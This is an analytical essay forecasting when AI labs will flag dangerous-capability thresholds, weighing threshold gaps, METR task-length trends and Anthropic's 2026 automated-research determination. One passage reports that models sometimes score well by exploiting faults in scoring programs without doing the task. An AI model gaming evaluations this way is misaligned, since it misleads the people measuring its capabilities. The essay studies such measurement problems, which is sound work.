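OpenAI's step from High to Critical in cyber took 208 days. With this second gap added, the two gaps total 411 days. The 90% range narrows to between about 11 days and about 3.9 years, with a median of 170 days. The upper end falls by almost two thirds, so the second gap seems very informative.

But this gap lies between two levels of one domain, and biology has been slower to move up a level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's definition of Critical for biology. A model meets it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or by completing the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. When OpenAI announced its Critical finding in cyber, 411 days had passed since its High flag in biology, with no Critical finding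 there.

If the calculation includes the cyber step, it should also include that unfinished wait. Under the exponential assumption, an unfinished wait adds its length to S but doesn't increase n. S becomes 411 + 411 = 822 days with n still at 2, and both ends of the range double, to about 21 days and 7.8 years. Most of the apparent gain in precision therefore came from counting the domain that had moved up a level and leaving out the one that hadn't.

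### Do the domains form a sequence?

Calling a domain "next" assumes an order that OpenAI has never given. Its *Preparedness Framework v2* lists the three domains side by side. Forecasters didn't agree on an order either. In July 2025, traders in Manifold's *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first*, which used the definitions from OpenAI's 2023 framework, gave machine-learning research 23%, persuasion 19%, help for a novice with a known weapon 17% and autonomous cyber exploits 15%. The favourite, machine-learning research, was the closest option to self-improvement, which the equal-gap projection places last.

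OpenAI's old Medium ratings covered biology, autonomy and cyber, so they can be used to test the equal-gap rule. The order was different in this earlier set, with autonomy, the predecessor of the self-improvement category, second and cyber last. Autonomy followed biology by 93 to 152 days, based only on the months of the ratings. Projecting the same interval forward from January 2025 would have put cyber between early April and early July. OpenAI rated deep research Medium in cyber in February, so the rule missed by more than a month.

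This check is limited because the Medium level for autonomy resembles today's self-improvement threshold only loosely. A model could meet it just by completing well-specified coding tasks in a toy repository. Binksmith and colleagues list o1-preview as Low in biology and Medium in cyber, the reverse of the ratings used here, but this appears to be a mistake. Their survey asked whether any model would reach Medium in cyber, which would have been pointless if o1-preview already had.

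If the three domains run in parallel, the second gap would naturally be longer than the first, on average. In a simple model, each domain independently triggers one warning, at the same constant rate r. After the first warning, two domains remain, so the next warning comes at a rate of 2r. The last then comes at a rate of r, so the average wait for it is twice as long. For OpenAI, doubling the gap from 203 days to 406 moves the median date from 27 August 2026 to 18 March 2027, without any change in how fast a domain develops.

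### Are the gaps the same kind of thing?

The formula also requires the gaps to be exchangeable. Before seeing them, we should have no reason to expect any particular gap to be longer than another, as with repeated draws from the same urn. Here we have several reasons to expect some gaps to be longer than others.

The thresholds measure different things, as OpenAI's definitions already make clear. Even *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for thresholds that companies could share, needs two measures: expected harm for misuse, and the rate of AI progress for automated AI research.

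The domains also differ in outside testing. According to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post that calls for independent evaluation, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator, while biology had two and cyber had three. Outside testers can find a capability the developer missed or cast doubt on one it thought it saw, so their absence could make the delay between a capability and its flag longer or shorter in self-improvement than in the other two domains.

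Developers also tend to raise flags when they launch products. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI warned on 10 December 2025 that its upcoming models would probably pose a high cyber risk. It raised the flag 57 days later, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. If two domains cross their thresholds between launches, the developer may flag both on the same day, which makes the gap zero. Postponing a launch for commercial reasons lengthens the gap even though the model's capability hasn't changed.

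Finally, one flag can delay the next. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described how new safeguards were guiding the pace of the company's model development. One of its two reasons was the evidence that Astra might be Critical in cyber. A slower pace would also delay a self-improvement flag, so, unlike independent draws from an urn, the later gap depends on what happened at the end of the earlier one.

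### Was the third domain chosen afterwards?

A projection is easy to confirm if you can choose which event it refers to after the events are known. For OpenAI, this objection has a decent answer, because the company fixed its three tracked categories in April 2025, before either High flag, and by February 2026 self-improvement was the only category not yet flagged.

However, a looser phrase such as "the next flag" would have allowed other candidates. After February 2026, OpenAI had four flags left to raise: Critical in each of the three domains and High in self-improvement. Its finding that Astra was Critical in cyber came on 1 September, five days after the projected date. Someone who wanted the projection to succeed could have called it accurate to within a week, even though OpenAI had already flagged that domain.

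This kind of luck isn't rare. Under the one-gap formula, any particular flag has about a 7% chance of falling within 30 days of the projected date. If four flags were independent and any of them would count as a success, the chance of at least one falling within that window would be about 27%. Being free to start from a warning instead of a flag would raise that chance further.

Anthropic's projection leaves more room for choice. Its policy has four thresholds, and the projection depends on the choice to place AI research two intervals after biology rather than one. With one interval, the projected date would have been in December 2025. Nobody seems to have written down either projection in advance, so a close match with events would be much weaker evidence than a match with a published forecast.

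### The best defence

The gap would be much more informative if progress in all the domains had a shared cause. Models might be getting better at biology, hacking and research mainly because they are improving in general. Each threshold would then be a point on a single scale of capability, and the time between warnings would depend on the distance between thresholds and the speed of progress. This is at least plausible, since the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute found capabilities improving rapidly in every domain it tested.

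A shared cause could make the gaps more regular than the exponential distribution allows, making the next one easier to predict. If gaps followed a gamma distribution (a bell-like curve that excludes negative values) with a standard deviation of half their average, the 90% range for the next gap after one of 203 days would be 59 to 698 days. If the standard deviation were a fifth of the average, the range would be 127 to 325 days, or mid-June to late December 2026. A government could plan around that narrower range, but somebody would first have to establish how regular the gaps are, which requires a good number of them, measured in the same way.

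We also need to know where the thresholds lie. Suppose general capability rises by 15 points a year on some index. It would rise by about 8 points in 203 days, so the biology and cyber thresholds would be about 8 points apart. If the self-improvement threshold is another 8 points up, the equal-gap projection holds. If it is 4 points up, the flag comes about 97 days after the cyber flag, and if it is 16 points up, about 389 days after. We can't tell from the first gap which case is right, because that gap doesn't measure the distance from cyber to self-improvement. Capability would also have to keep rising at the same rate, and the delay between reaching a threshold and announcing it would have to be about the same each time.

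Nobody has measured those distances. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a minimum threshold for cyber, but with important uncertainties in the numbers. For biology, the proposal still lacks expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack.

Two OpenAI models also give a direct reason to doubt that a general index can locate the self-improvement threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two are very close on OpenAI's own capability index, yet OpenAI determined that only Astra met High in self-improvement. Models with similar scores can fall on opposite sides of a threshold, but these two also differed substantially on a number of other tests, so the index seems to miss some of what separates them.

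## What do trends in task length add?

Time horizons give forecasters a rate of progress fitted to many models over several years, so they don't have to rely on the single interval between OpenAI's biological and cyber flags. But time horizons don't show how capable a model must be to reach the next threshold. To get a date, forecasters have to choose a time horizon to represent that threshold, and there is no agreed way to do that.

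### How METR turns tasks into a trend

METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to complete each task as quickly as they can. It uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Where METR lacks reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

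METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

**ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b × log₂(H ÷ t)**

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, H is the 50% time horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. If b is 0.69, the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length, so a model with a 16-hour horizon would have 4 to 1 odds of success, or an 80% chance, on a four-hour task.

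The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, for models that set a record when they came out. The slope gives the doubling time.

The smooth curve doesn't show how much results vary between tasks. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

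### Which doubling time?

METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. It reported that the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. The estimate from 2019 combines old and new measurements because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

The newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), presents METR's evidence on the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research. According to The Information's account of the results, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the task-length horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but the doubling time is close to the four months reported for METR's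 earlier chart in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Later reading, earlier chart | About 4 months | 8 times |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

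The argument for ignoring the early years is that the trend changed in 2024. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability clearly accelerated around when the first reasoning models appeared. Developers train those models heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

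The same cause could make the faster trend temporary. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates from the January data that growth is about ten times a year. It predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can't keep growing faster than the rest of the budget. If the 3.6-month figure is right, any slowdown by November 2026 was small.

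The 89-day figure is also sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR changed its tasks in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, and the one since 2023 fell from 165 to 131. The new tasks lowered the estimates for early versions of GPT-4 and raised those for recent models, which made the trend steeper. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023 and none for the trend since 2024. Four months is a sensible central figure because it falls inside that interval and is only slightly slower than the November reading.

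### From 16 hours to a working year

Rearranging the formula for the doubling time gives the projection:

**time = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)**

METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at 16 hours or more. A plausible target for automated research is a working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is 125 times as long as 16 hours, so the horizon has to double about seven times. At four months per doubling, that takes about 28 months.

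The table also includes a projection that starts later, at Astra's launch in September 2026, and counts a work week as 40 hours. From that date, the horizon needs 5.6 doublings.

| Doubling time | Date of a 2,000-hour horizon, from 16 hours in March 2026 | From 40 hours in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | November 2027 | January 2028 |
| 3.6 months | April 2028 | May 2028 |
| 4 months | July 2028 | July 2028 |
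| 131 days | September 2028 | September 2028 |
| 196 days | December 2029 | September 2029 |

The two starting points agree well, because going from 16 to 40 hours in under six months is about one doubling every 130 days. METR's staff might not have expected this growth. In an informal poll, ten of them gave an average chance of 29% that the 50% horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026, assuming METR still reported a comparable measure.

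The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses time horizons to forecast an "automated coder", an AI that could take over all the coding at an AI company. It has reduced the horizon it requires from three years to one, a difference of about 1.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, this change alone brings the forecast forward by more than six months, without any improvement in the models. On the four-month line, a one-year horizon arrives in July 2028 and a three-year horizon in January 2029.

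AI Futures has tended to forecast earlier dates than a straight-line projection. Naam recounts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the original *AI 2027* scenario had models completing tasks that take months by November 2026, and more than a year by the end of 2027. Even the 89-day line gives about 110 hours for late November 2026, or just under three working weeks, and METR's figure for Astra is about one week. The group's later model is closer to the simple projection. Todd wrote in spring 2026, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that this model put takeoff, when AI begins to speed up its own development dramatically, about two years away, which would be spring 2028.

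A forecast can give earlier dates than the straight line if it assumes that each doubling takes less time than the one before. As Todd explains the argument, an AI that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months too. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Seven doublings then take 21 months instead of 28, so the horizon reaches a working year in December 2027. The total time for all further doublings also approaches a limit of 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite in July 2029. If each doubling took 10% longer instead, seven would take 38 months and end in May 2029.

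A commenter on Todd's post replies, reasonably, that a junior developer who can manage a feature over several weeks can't necessarily direct a project with a million lines of code over several years. Longer tasks may call for different skills, which could make later doublings harder. METR found in 2025 that exponential growth at a constant rate fitted the data much better than growth at a rising rate. However, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR has since measured Anthropic's in-house capability index rising 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, so it isn't safe to assume a constant pace either.

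### The 203-day gap in doublings

OpenAI flagged cyber 203 days after it flagged biology. That gap is 2.3 doublings in task length on the fastest trend, which doubles every 89 days, 1.7 if doubling takes four months, and 1.0 if it takes 196 days. At the middle rate, the best models could handle tasks about three times as long when OpenAI flagged cyber as when it flagged biology.

The time horizons of the flagged models give a less clear picture. METR's list has no entry for ChatGPT agent, the model OpenAI flagged for biology. The nearest substitutes are o3, which OpenAI released three months earlier, and GPT-5, which came three weeks later. METR puts o3 at 121 minutes and GPT-5 at 214. GPT-5.3-Codex, the model OpenAI flagged for cyber, reportedly has a horizon of about 6.5 hours (390 minutes), which is 1.7 doublings above o3 but only 0.9 above GPT-5.

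It isn't clear which substitute is better. ChatGPT agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, which favours the larger number. Either way, the uncertainty is large. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes, and its upper end is above the estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.6, which METR estimates has a time horizon of 12 hours, in the same month as GPT-5.3-Codex (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). From GPT-5 to the best model of February 2026, the time horizon doubled 1.7 times. A trend fitted to record-setting models describes the industry, and an individual company can be well behind that trend when it issues a warning.

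Converting the gap into doublings of task length changes the projection only if the doubling time changes. At four months per doubling, 203 days is about 1.7 doublings, and converting back at the same rate gives 203 days again. At 3.6 months per doubling, the same number of doublings would take about 183 days, so the equal-gap projection for self-improvement would move from 27 August to 7 August 2026.

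The conversion does show how far apart the two projections are. The equal-gap rule assumes that OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement is as far above cyber as cyber is above biology. Starting from 6.5 hours, a further 0.9 to 2.3 doublings would put the threshold at a horizon of 12 to 32 hours, or a few days' work at most. The longer projection assumes a working year, which is more than eight doublings above 6.5 hours. Knowing the doubling time more precisely cannot settle which assumption is closer to the truth.

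### Thresholds without hours

None of the current policies states a threshold in hours. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement refers to a mid-career engineer, and a forecaster could argue that a good one works independently for weeks at a time, so the matching horizon is a few hundred hours. Another could argue for a horizon of a year, since research projects last that long. If task length doubles every four months, it reaches 160 hours in April 2027 and 2,000 hours in July 2028, 15 months later.

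Completing long tasks is also only part of research. METR's November update included work that requires judgement, and the models did poorly at it. METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that the models designed useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model could reach a time horizon of a year on tasks with checkable answers and still be unable to choose a research question worth pursuing.

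This weakens any claim that a long task horizon is enough for automated research. It matters less when horizons are used to estimate how much AI speeds up research, because a company can speed up its research a good deal by automating the coding while people still choose the questions.

### Half the time or most of the time

A model that fails half the time still needs somebody to check its work, and time horizons at 80% success are much shorter than at 50%. Todd gives Opus 4.6 about 14 hours at 50%, slightly above Lee's figure, but only one hour at 80%. Naam reports that METR's chart shows four hours at 80% for Mythos Preview.

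METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. If so, requiring 80% success delays the date but doesn't change the growth rate. The 80% horizon needs nine doublings to go from four hours to a working year of 2,000 hours, while the 50% horizon needs seven. If horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon would reach a working year in March 2029, eight months after the 50% horizon.

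Evidence from real work suggests a bigger problem. Naam compares METR's tasks with data on how AI agents perform inside two companies, and puts the 80% horizon at around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. He calculates that projections from benchmarks are 33 times too high for OpenAI. A factor of 33 is five doublings, so real work would lag benchmarks by 20 months if both horizons doubled every four months. Naam argues that horizons on real work grow much more slowly.

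OpenAI's own numbers partly support him. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, its agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each pair of points gives a rough horizon for real research work:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
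|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

(The calculation treats the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints.)

The horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, not far from METR's trend, while the horizon at 80% barely moved. The agents got much better at long tasks without becoming reliable at short ones, so the curve became flatter. These estimates are crude because each curve has only two points and the 80% horizon is well outside the range of both. But they show how Naam and the forecasters he criticizes can see different trends in similar data.

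The success rate to use when estimating when a threshold will be reached depends on what the threshold requires. An assistant that succeeds half the time can save a researcher a lot of work if checking the result is quick. Fully replacing the research staff requires a success rate much closer to 80%, or higher, so the slow growth in task length at that rate matters more for OpenAI's Critical threshold than for its High one.

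### A measure near its ceiling

METR can estimate a model's time horizon well only if it has tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks "nearly saturated", and from May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The uncertainty was already large by then. Lee notes that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Starting from five hours instead of 66 adds 3.7 doublings to any projection, or 15 months at four months per doubling. An error in the starting point can matter as much as the choice between the 89-day and four-month trends, which reach tasks of a working year about eight months apart.

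The starting point of the projection above has the same problem, since "16 hours or more" sets no upper limit. Todd used Anthropic's capability index to estimate that Mythos Preview's horizon was around 40 hours. That would put it level with Astra, a model from six months later, which doesn't fit a doubling time of 3.6 months. Todd's estimate was probably too high. The same method also predicted an 80% horizon of about six hours for Mythos, but METR's chart shows four.

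METR responded to the ceiling by adding longer tasks in November, and the new results are more reliable for models like Astra. But timing people on tasks that take weeks is expensive. In the January set, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and used estimates for the rest.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and biased sample of people on contrived tasks, and that we can learn almost nothing from the resulting chart about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. METR accepts part of this criticism. Its contractors know less about each task than an employee would, so it thinks its times are probably too long.

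That kind of error distorts the horizons more than the trend. If every human time were twice what it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. Models would reach a horizon of one working year one doubling time later than projected. The doubling time would be wrong, however, if the error differed between short and long tasks, and METR has measured few of the long ones. Witkin is right that we can't use the chart to predict when AI will replace a given profession, but he goes too far in dismissing it as a measure of how fast models are improving on one kind of work.

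Cheating also complicates the estimates. Models sometimes get a good score without doing the task, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program, and METR has to decide how to count these runs. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. The difference is at least 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

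Counting cheating as failure is the better rule, since a cheating model hasn't done the work. But the model might have been able to complete the task honestly, so the 11-hour estimate may be too low. The more often models cheat, the more the measured trend depends on METR's ability to catch them.

### The checkpoint of two to eight hours

Anthropic once used task length as a marker. Its October 2024 policy included a checkpoint on the way to its AI research threshold. A model would reach the checkpoint if it could do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This would show that the threshold might be getting closer, but not that the model had reached it.

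When Anthropic's models reached this range depends on the success rate used. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had a 50% horizon of 101 minutes in METR's January estimates, just below the range. Anthropic tested it against its AI research threshold and concluded that the model fell short. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was inside the range at 320 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had passed the top by February 2026. At 80% success, Opus 4.6's horizon was still below two hours, and Mythos Preview entered the range in spring 2026.

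Anthropic determined on 10 November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold. Opus 4.5 was inside the range on the 50% measure about a year before that, and Mythos Preview was inside it on the 80% measure about seven months before. Either result would have been a useful warning for a company that needs time to build safeguards, and the company would not have had to guess which horizon corresponds to the threshold.

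The checkpoint was imprecise, though. Its range of two to eight hours covers two doublings, or eight months at the four-month pace, so one model could enter the range long before another left it. Anthropic also rewrote the threshold several times after October 2024. It chose the checkpoint before the final wording existed, so some of the agreement between the checkpoint's warning and the threshold may be luck.

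## When did the AI research thresholds follow, and how did the projections do?

Anthropic and OpenAI flagged AI research within a week of each other. Anthropic determined on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold, 537 days after its biological flag. On 17 November, 285 days after its cyber flag, OpenAI reported in the GPT-6.2 system card that one of the two models met High in self-improvement. Both flags came later than the equal-gap projections, Anthropic's by 131 days and OpenAI's by 82.

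Both dates are public, but Anthropic has not released most of the evidence behind its date. The company arguably crossed its threshold on one of several earlier dates.

### How Anthropic reached its determination

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 still fell short of the AI research threshold then in its policy. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on the model and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

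Later surveys drew similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question the staff answered and how long they spent on it. It also asks Anthropic to give its own view of the speed-up, with reasons, and to stop publishing such surveys if the company doesn't find them informative.

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, describing its models as of 15 July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. A test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers still separated the models. An unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi's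 *Anthropic Risk Report*.

In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR also saw a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup factor just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A leading indicator here measures research as it happens, before the benefit shows up in new models' test scores.

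The figure was 1.97, so "less than 2" was accurate, but few readers would guess from it how close the figure was to 2. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July.

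In September, Anthropic published an index of AI's role in its own AI research, on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* defines leading as completing most of a task from a high-level prompt, with human oversight. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured.

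The determination itself came in a share prospectus. Anthropic was about to go public, and it revised one paragraph of its filing twice in 15 days:

| Filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold |
| 2 November | It had in the past failed to notice such an acceleration until afterwards, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
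| 10 November | It had determined that it met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The third version drops the sentence about current models. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 the day before. In the system card, the company said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The model also did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff. The card and the filing are compatible because the card covers one model, while the filing covers the company's expected progress.

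The share sale partly explains the timing of Anthropic's disclosure. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* describes the 2 November amendment, which added third-quarter results, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the 10 November amendment set a price range for the shares. A company selling shares has a legal reason to disclose a risk it knows about, and each amendment gave Anthropic an opportunity to do so. Without the sale, Anthropic might well have waited until its next risk report. OpenAI tends to flag thresholds when it launches products, and the timing of Anthropic's flag seems to have depended similarly on its schedule of legal filings.

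### What METR found inside the company

METR had published a second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November, and it is the best outside evidence on whether the threshold had been met. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to an account on the blog thezvi, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also conducted about 15 interviews, which left out particularly sensitive topics. They then gave Anthropic a report of around 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

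The main figure that has held up comes from METR's comparison of how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose on AECI, the company's capability index, before and after October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's plainer version, that Anthropic appeared to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

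That estimate depends heavily on three models that nobody outside Anthropic had used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. They sit at the far end of the trend line, where points affect the slope most. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, which did not include the newest of the three, had given about 1.7. thezvi concedes that, with public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and the rate did not otherwise change.

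METR judges overall, based partly on the redacted material, that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Most of the staff on the project held this view, though some disagreed.

The threshold depends on the cause of the acceleration as much as on its speed. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute had not started growing faster. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but other causes probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. Anthropic had given a similar account in August.

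Little of the evidence for the 80% is public. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode on the report, Rodriguez cites the timing as evidence, because the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. Researchers told METR that AI had sped up their areas a lot, mostly by assisting them. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR rightly treats those polls as very weak evidence.

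Another way to judge whether a doubled pace is believable is to work out how much faster the researchers would have to be. Cotra (2026) does this in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

1. Capabilities grow through more training compute and through better algorithms, and AI research speeds up only the second. If each normally contributes half of the growth, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total, since ½ + ½ × 3 = 2. If algorithms contribute two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
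2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power isn't growing any faster, the speed-up in algorithms is the square root of the speed-up in labour. Labour must then go four to nine times as fast.
3. New ideas get harder to find as research advances, so holding a faster pace takes ever more labour. After several months of it, the necessary figure might be about ten.

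Ten is close to the 12 that staff reported, but the match is not good confirmation, because the polls are poor evidence and the ten depends on assumptions that could easily move it by a factor of two. A sceptic who finds it hard to believe that Anthropic's researchers are getting ten days' work out of every day could instead conclude that probably either the pace has not doubled or AI is responsible for less of the increase than METR thinks.

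### The case for a smaller number

Rodriguez thinks the best objection she has seen comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs tend to produce a one-off jump in ability. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 index points a year and gained 19 in the last year. If 5 of the 19 came from the jump, the underlying pace is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the earlier pace. Ord's own estimate of the acceleration is also about 1.4.

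METR's finding on compute doesn't fully address his point. A company can increase its training compute steadily for several years and still use an unusually large share of it on one model, which would make the scores jump without any change in the trend.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the index was never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left visible. METR does report that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. On the public evidence alone, though, 1.4 is about as defensible as 1.9. It is reasonable to prefer the higher figure because of METR's reputation and its 11 weeks of access, but readers who do so are trusting METR's judgement about documents they can't see, rather than a chart they can check.

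Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when measured against competitors' models than against the company's own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' were. If Anthropic was catching up, the 1.9 figure may have been calculated from a baseline that was too low. If the earlier pace was 20% below what it should have been, correcting the baseline reduces 1.9 to about 1.5. METR lists an unusually low growth rate in 2023–2025 among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration. However, Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and was convinced.

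METR also redid the analysis with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and some models left out, and almost every version gave a figure around 2. The 1.9 estimate is therefore not an artefact of one choice. These checks are a weaker answer to Ord's argument, because the jump he describes is in the data whichever benchmarks are used.

The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, and messier research may not have sped up as much. But METR has also seen growth in the index understate real-world effects. In mathematics, for example, scores had not risen much faster even as AI began to solve famous open problems.

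Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who serves as its responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the material was commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its policy. His second reason has some merit, because publishing methods for faster research would worsen the risk METR was trying to measure. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic could publish so few of its forecasts, which the determination rested on five days later.

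### Does 1.9 count as a doubling?

Cotra compared METR's report with Anthropic's policy and concluded on 6 November that the company had already crossed the threshold, though the numbers leave some doubt.

Treating METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the index was rising at least twice as fast as before. METR's wider judgement is centred on 2, which makes the chance close to 50%.

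Anthropic's policy also demands a doubling against two baselines, and one of them is the pace the company would expect today without significant help from AI. On METR's figures, the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.2. The present pace is then only 1.6 times that baseline, and it would have to reach 2.4 times the old rate to count as double. (This assumes that the 80% divides up the extra speed in a simple way. If progress without AI would by now have been slowing down, the no-AI baseline is lower and the ratio higher.)

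This may be why Anthropic relied on expectations, which makes sense for a company that admits it noticed an earlier acceleration only after the fact. But Zinner points out that the filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them. METR saw forecasts for a future model but could not share them, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic expects the doubling next month or next year.

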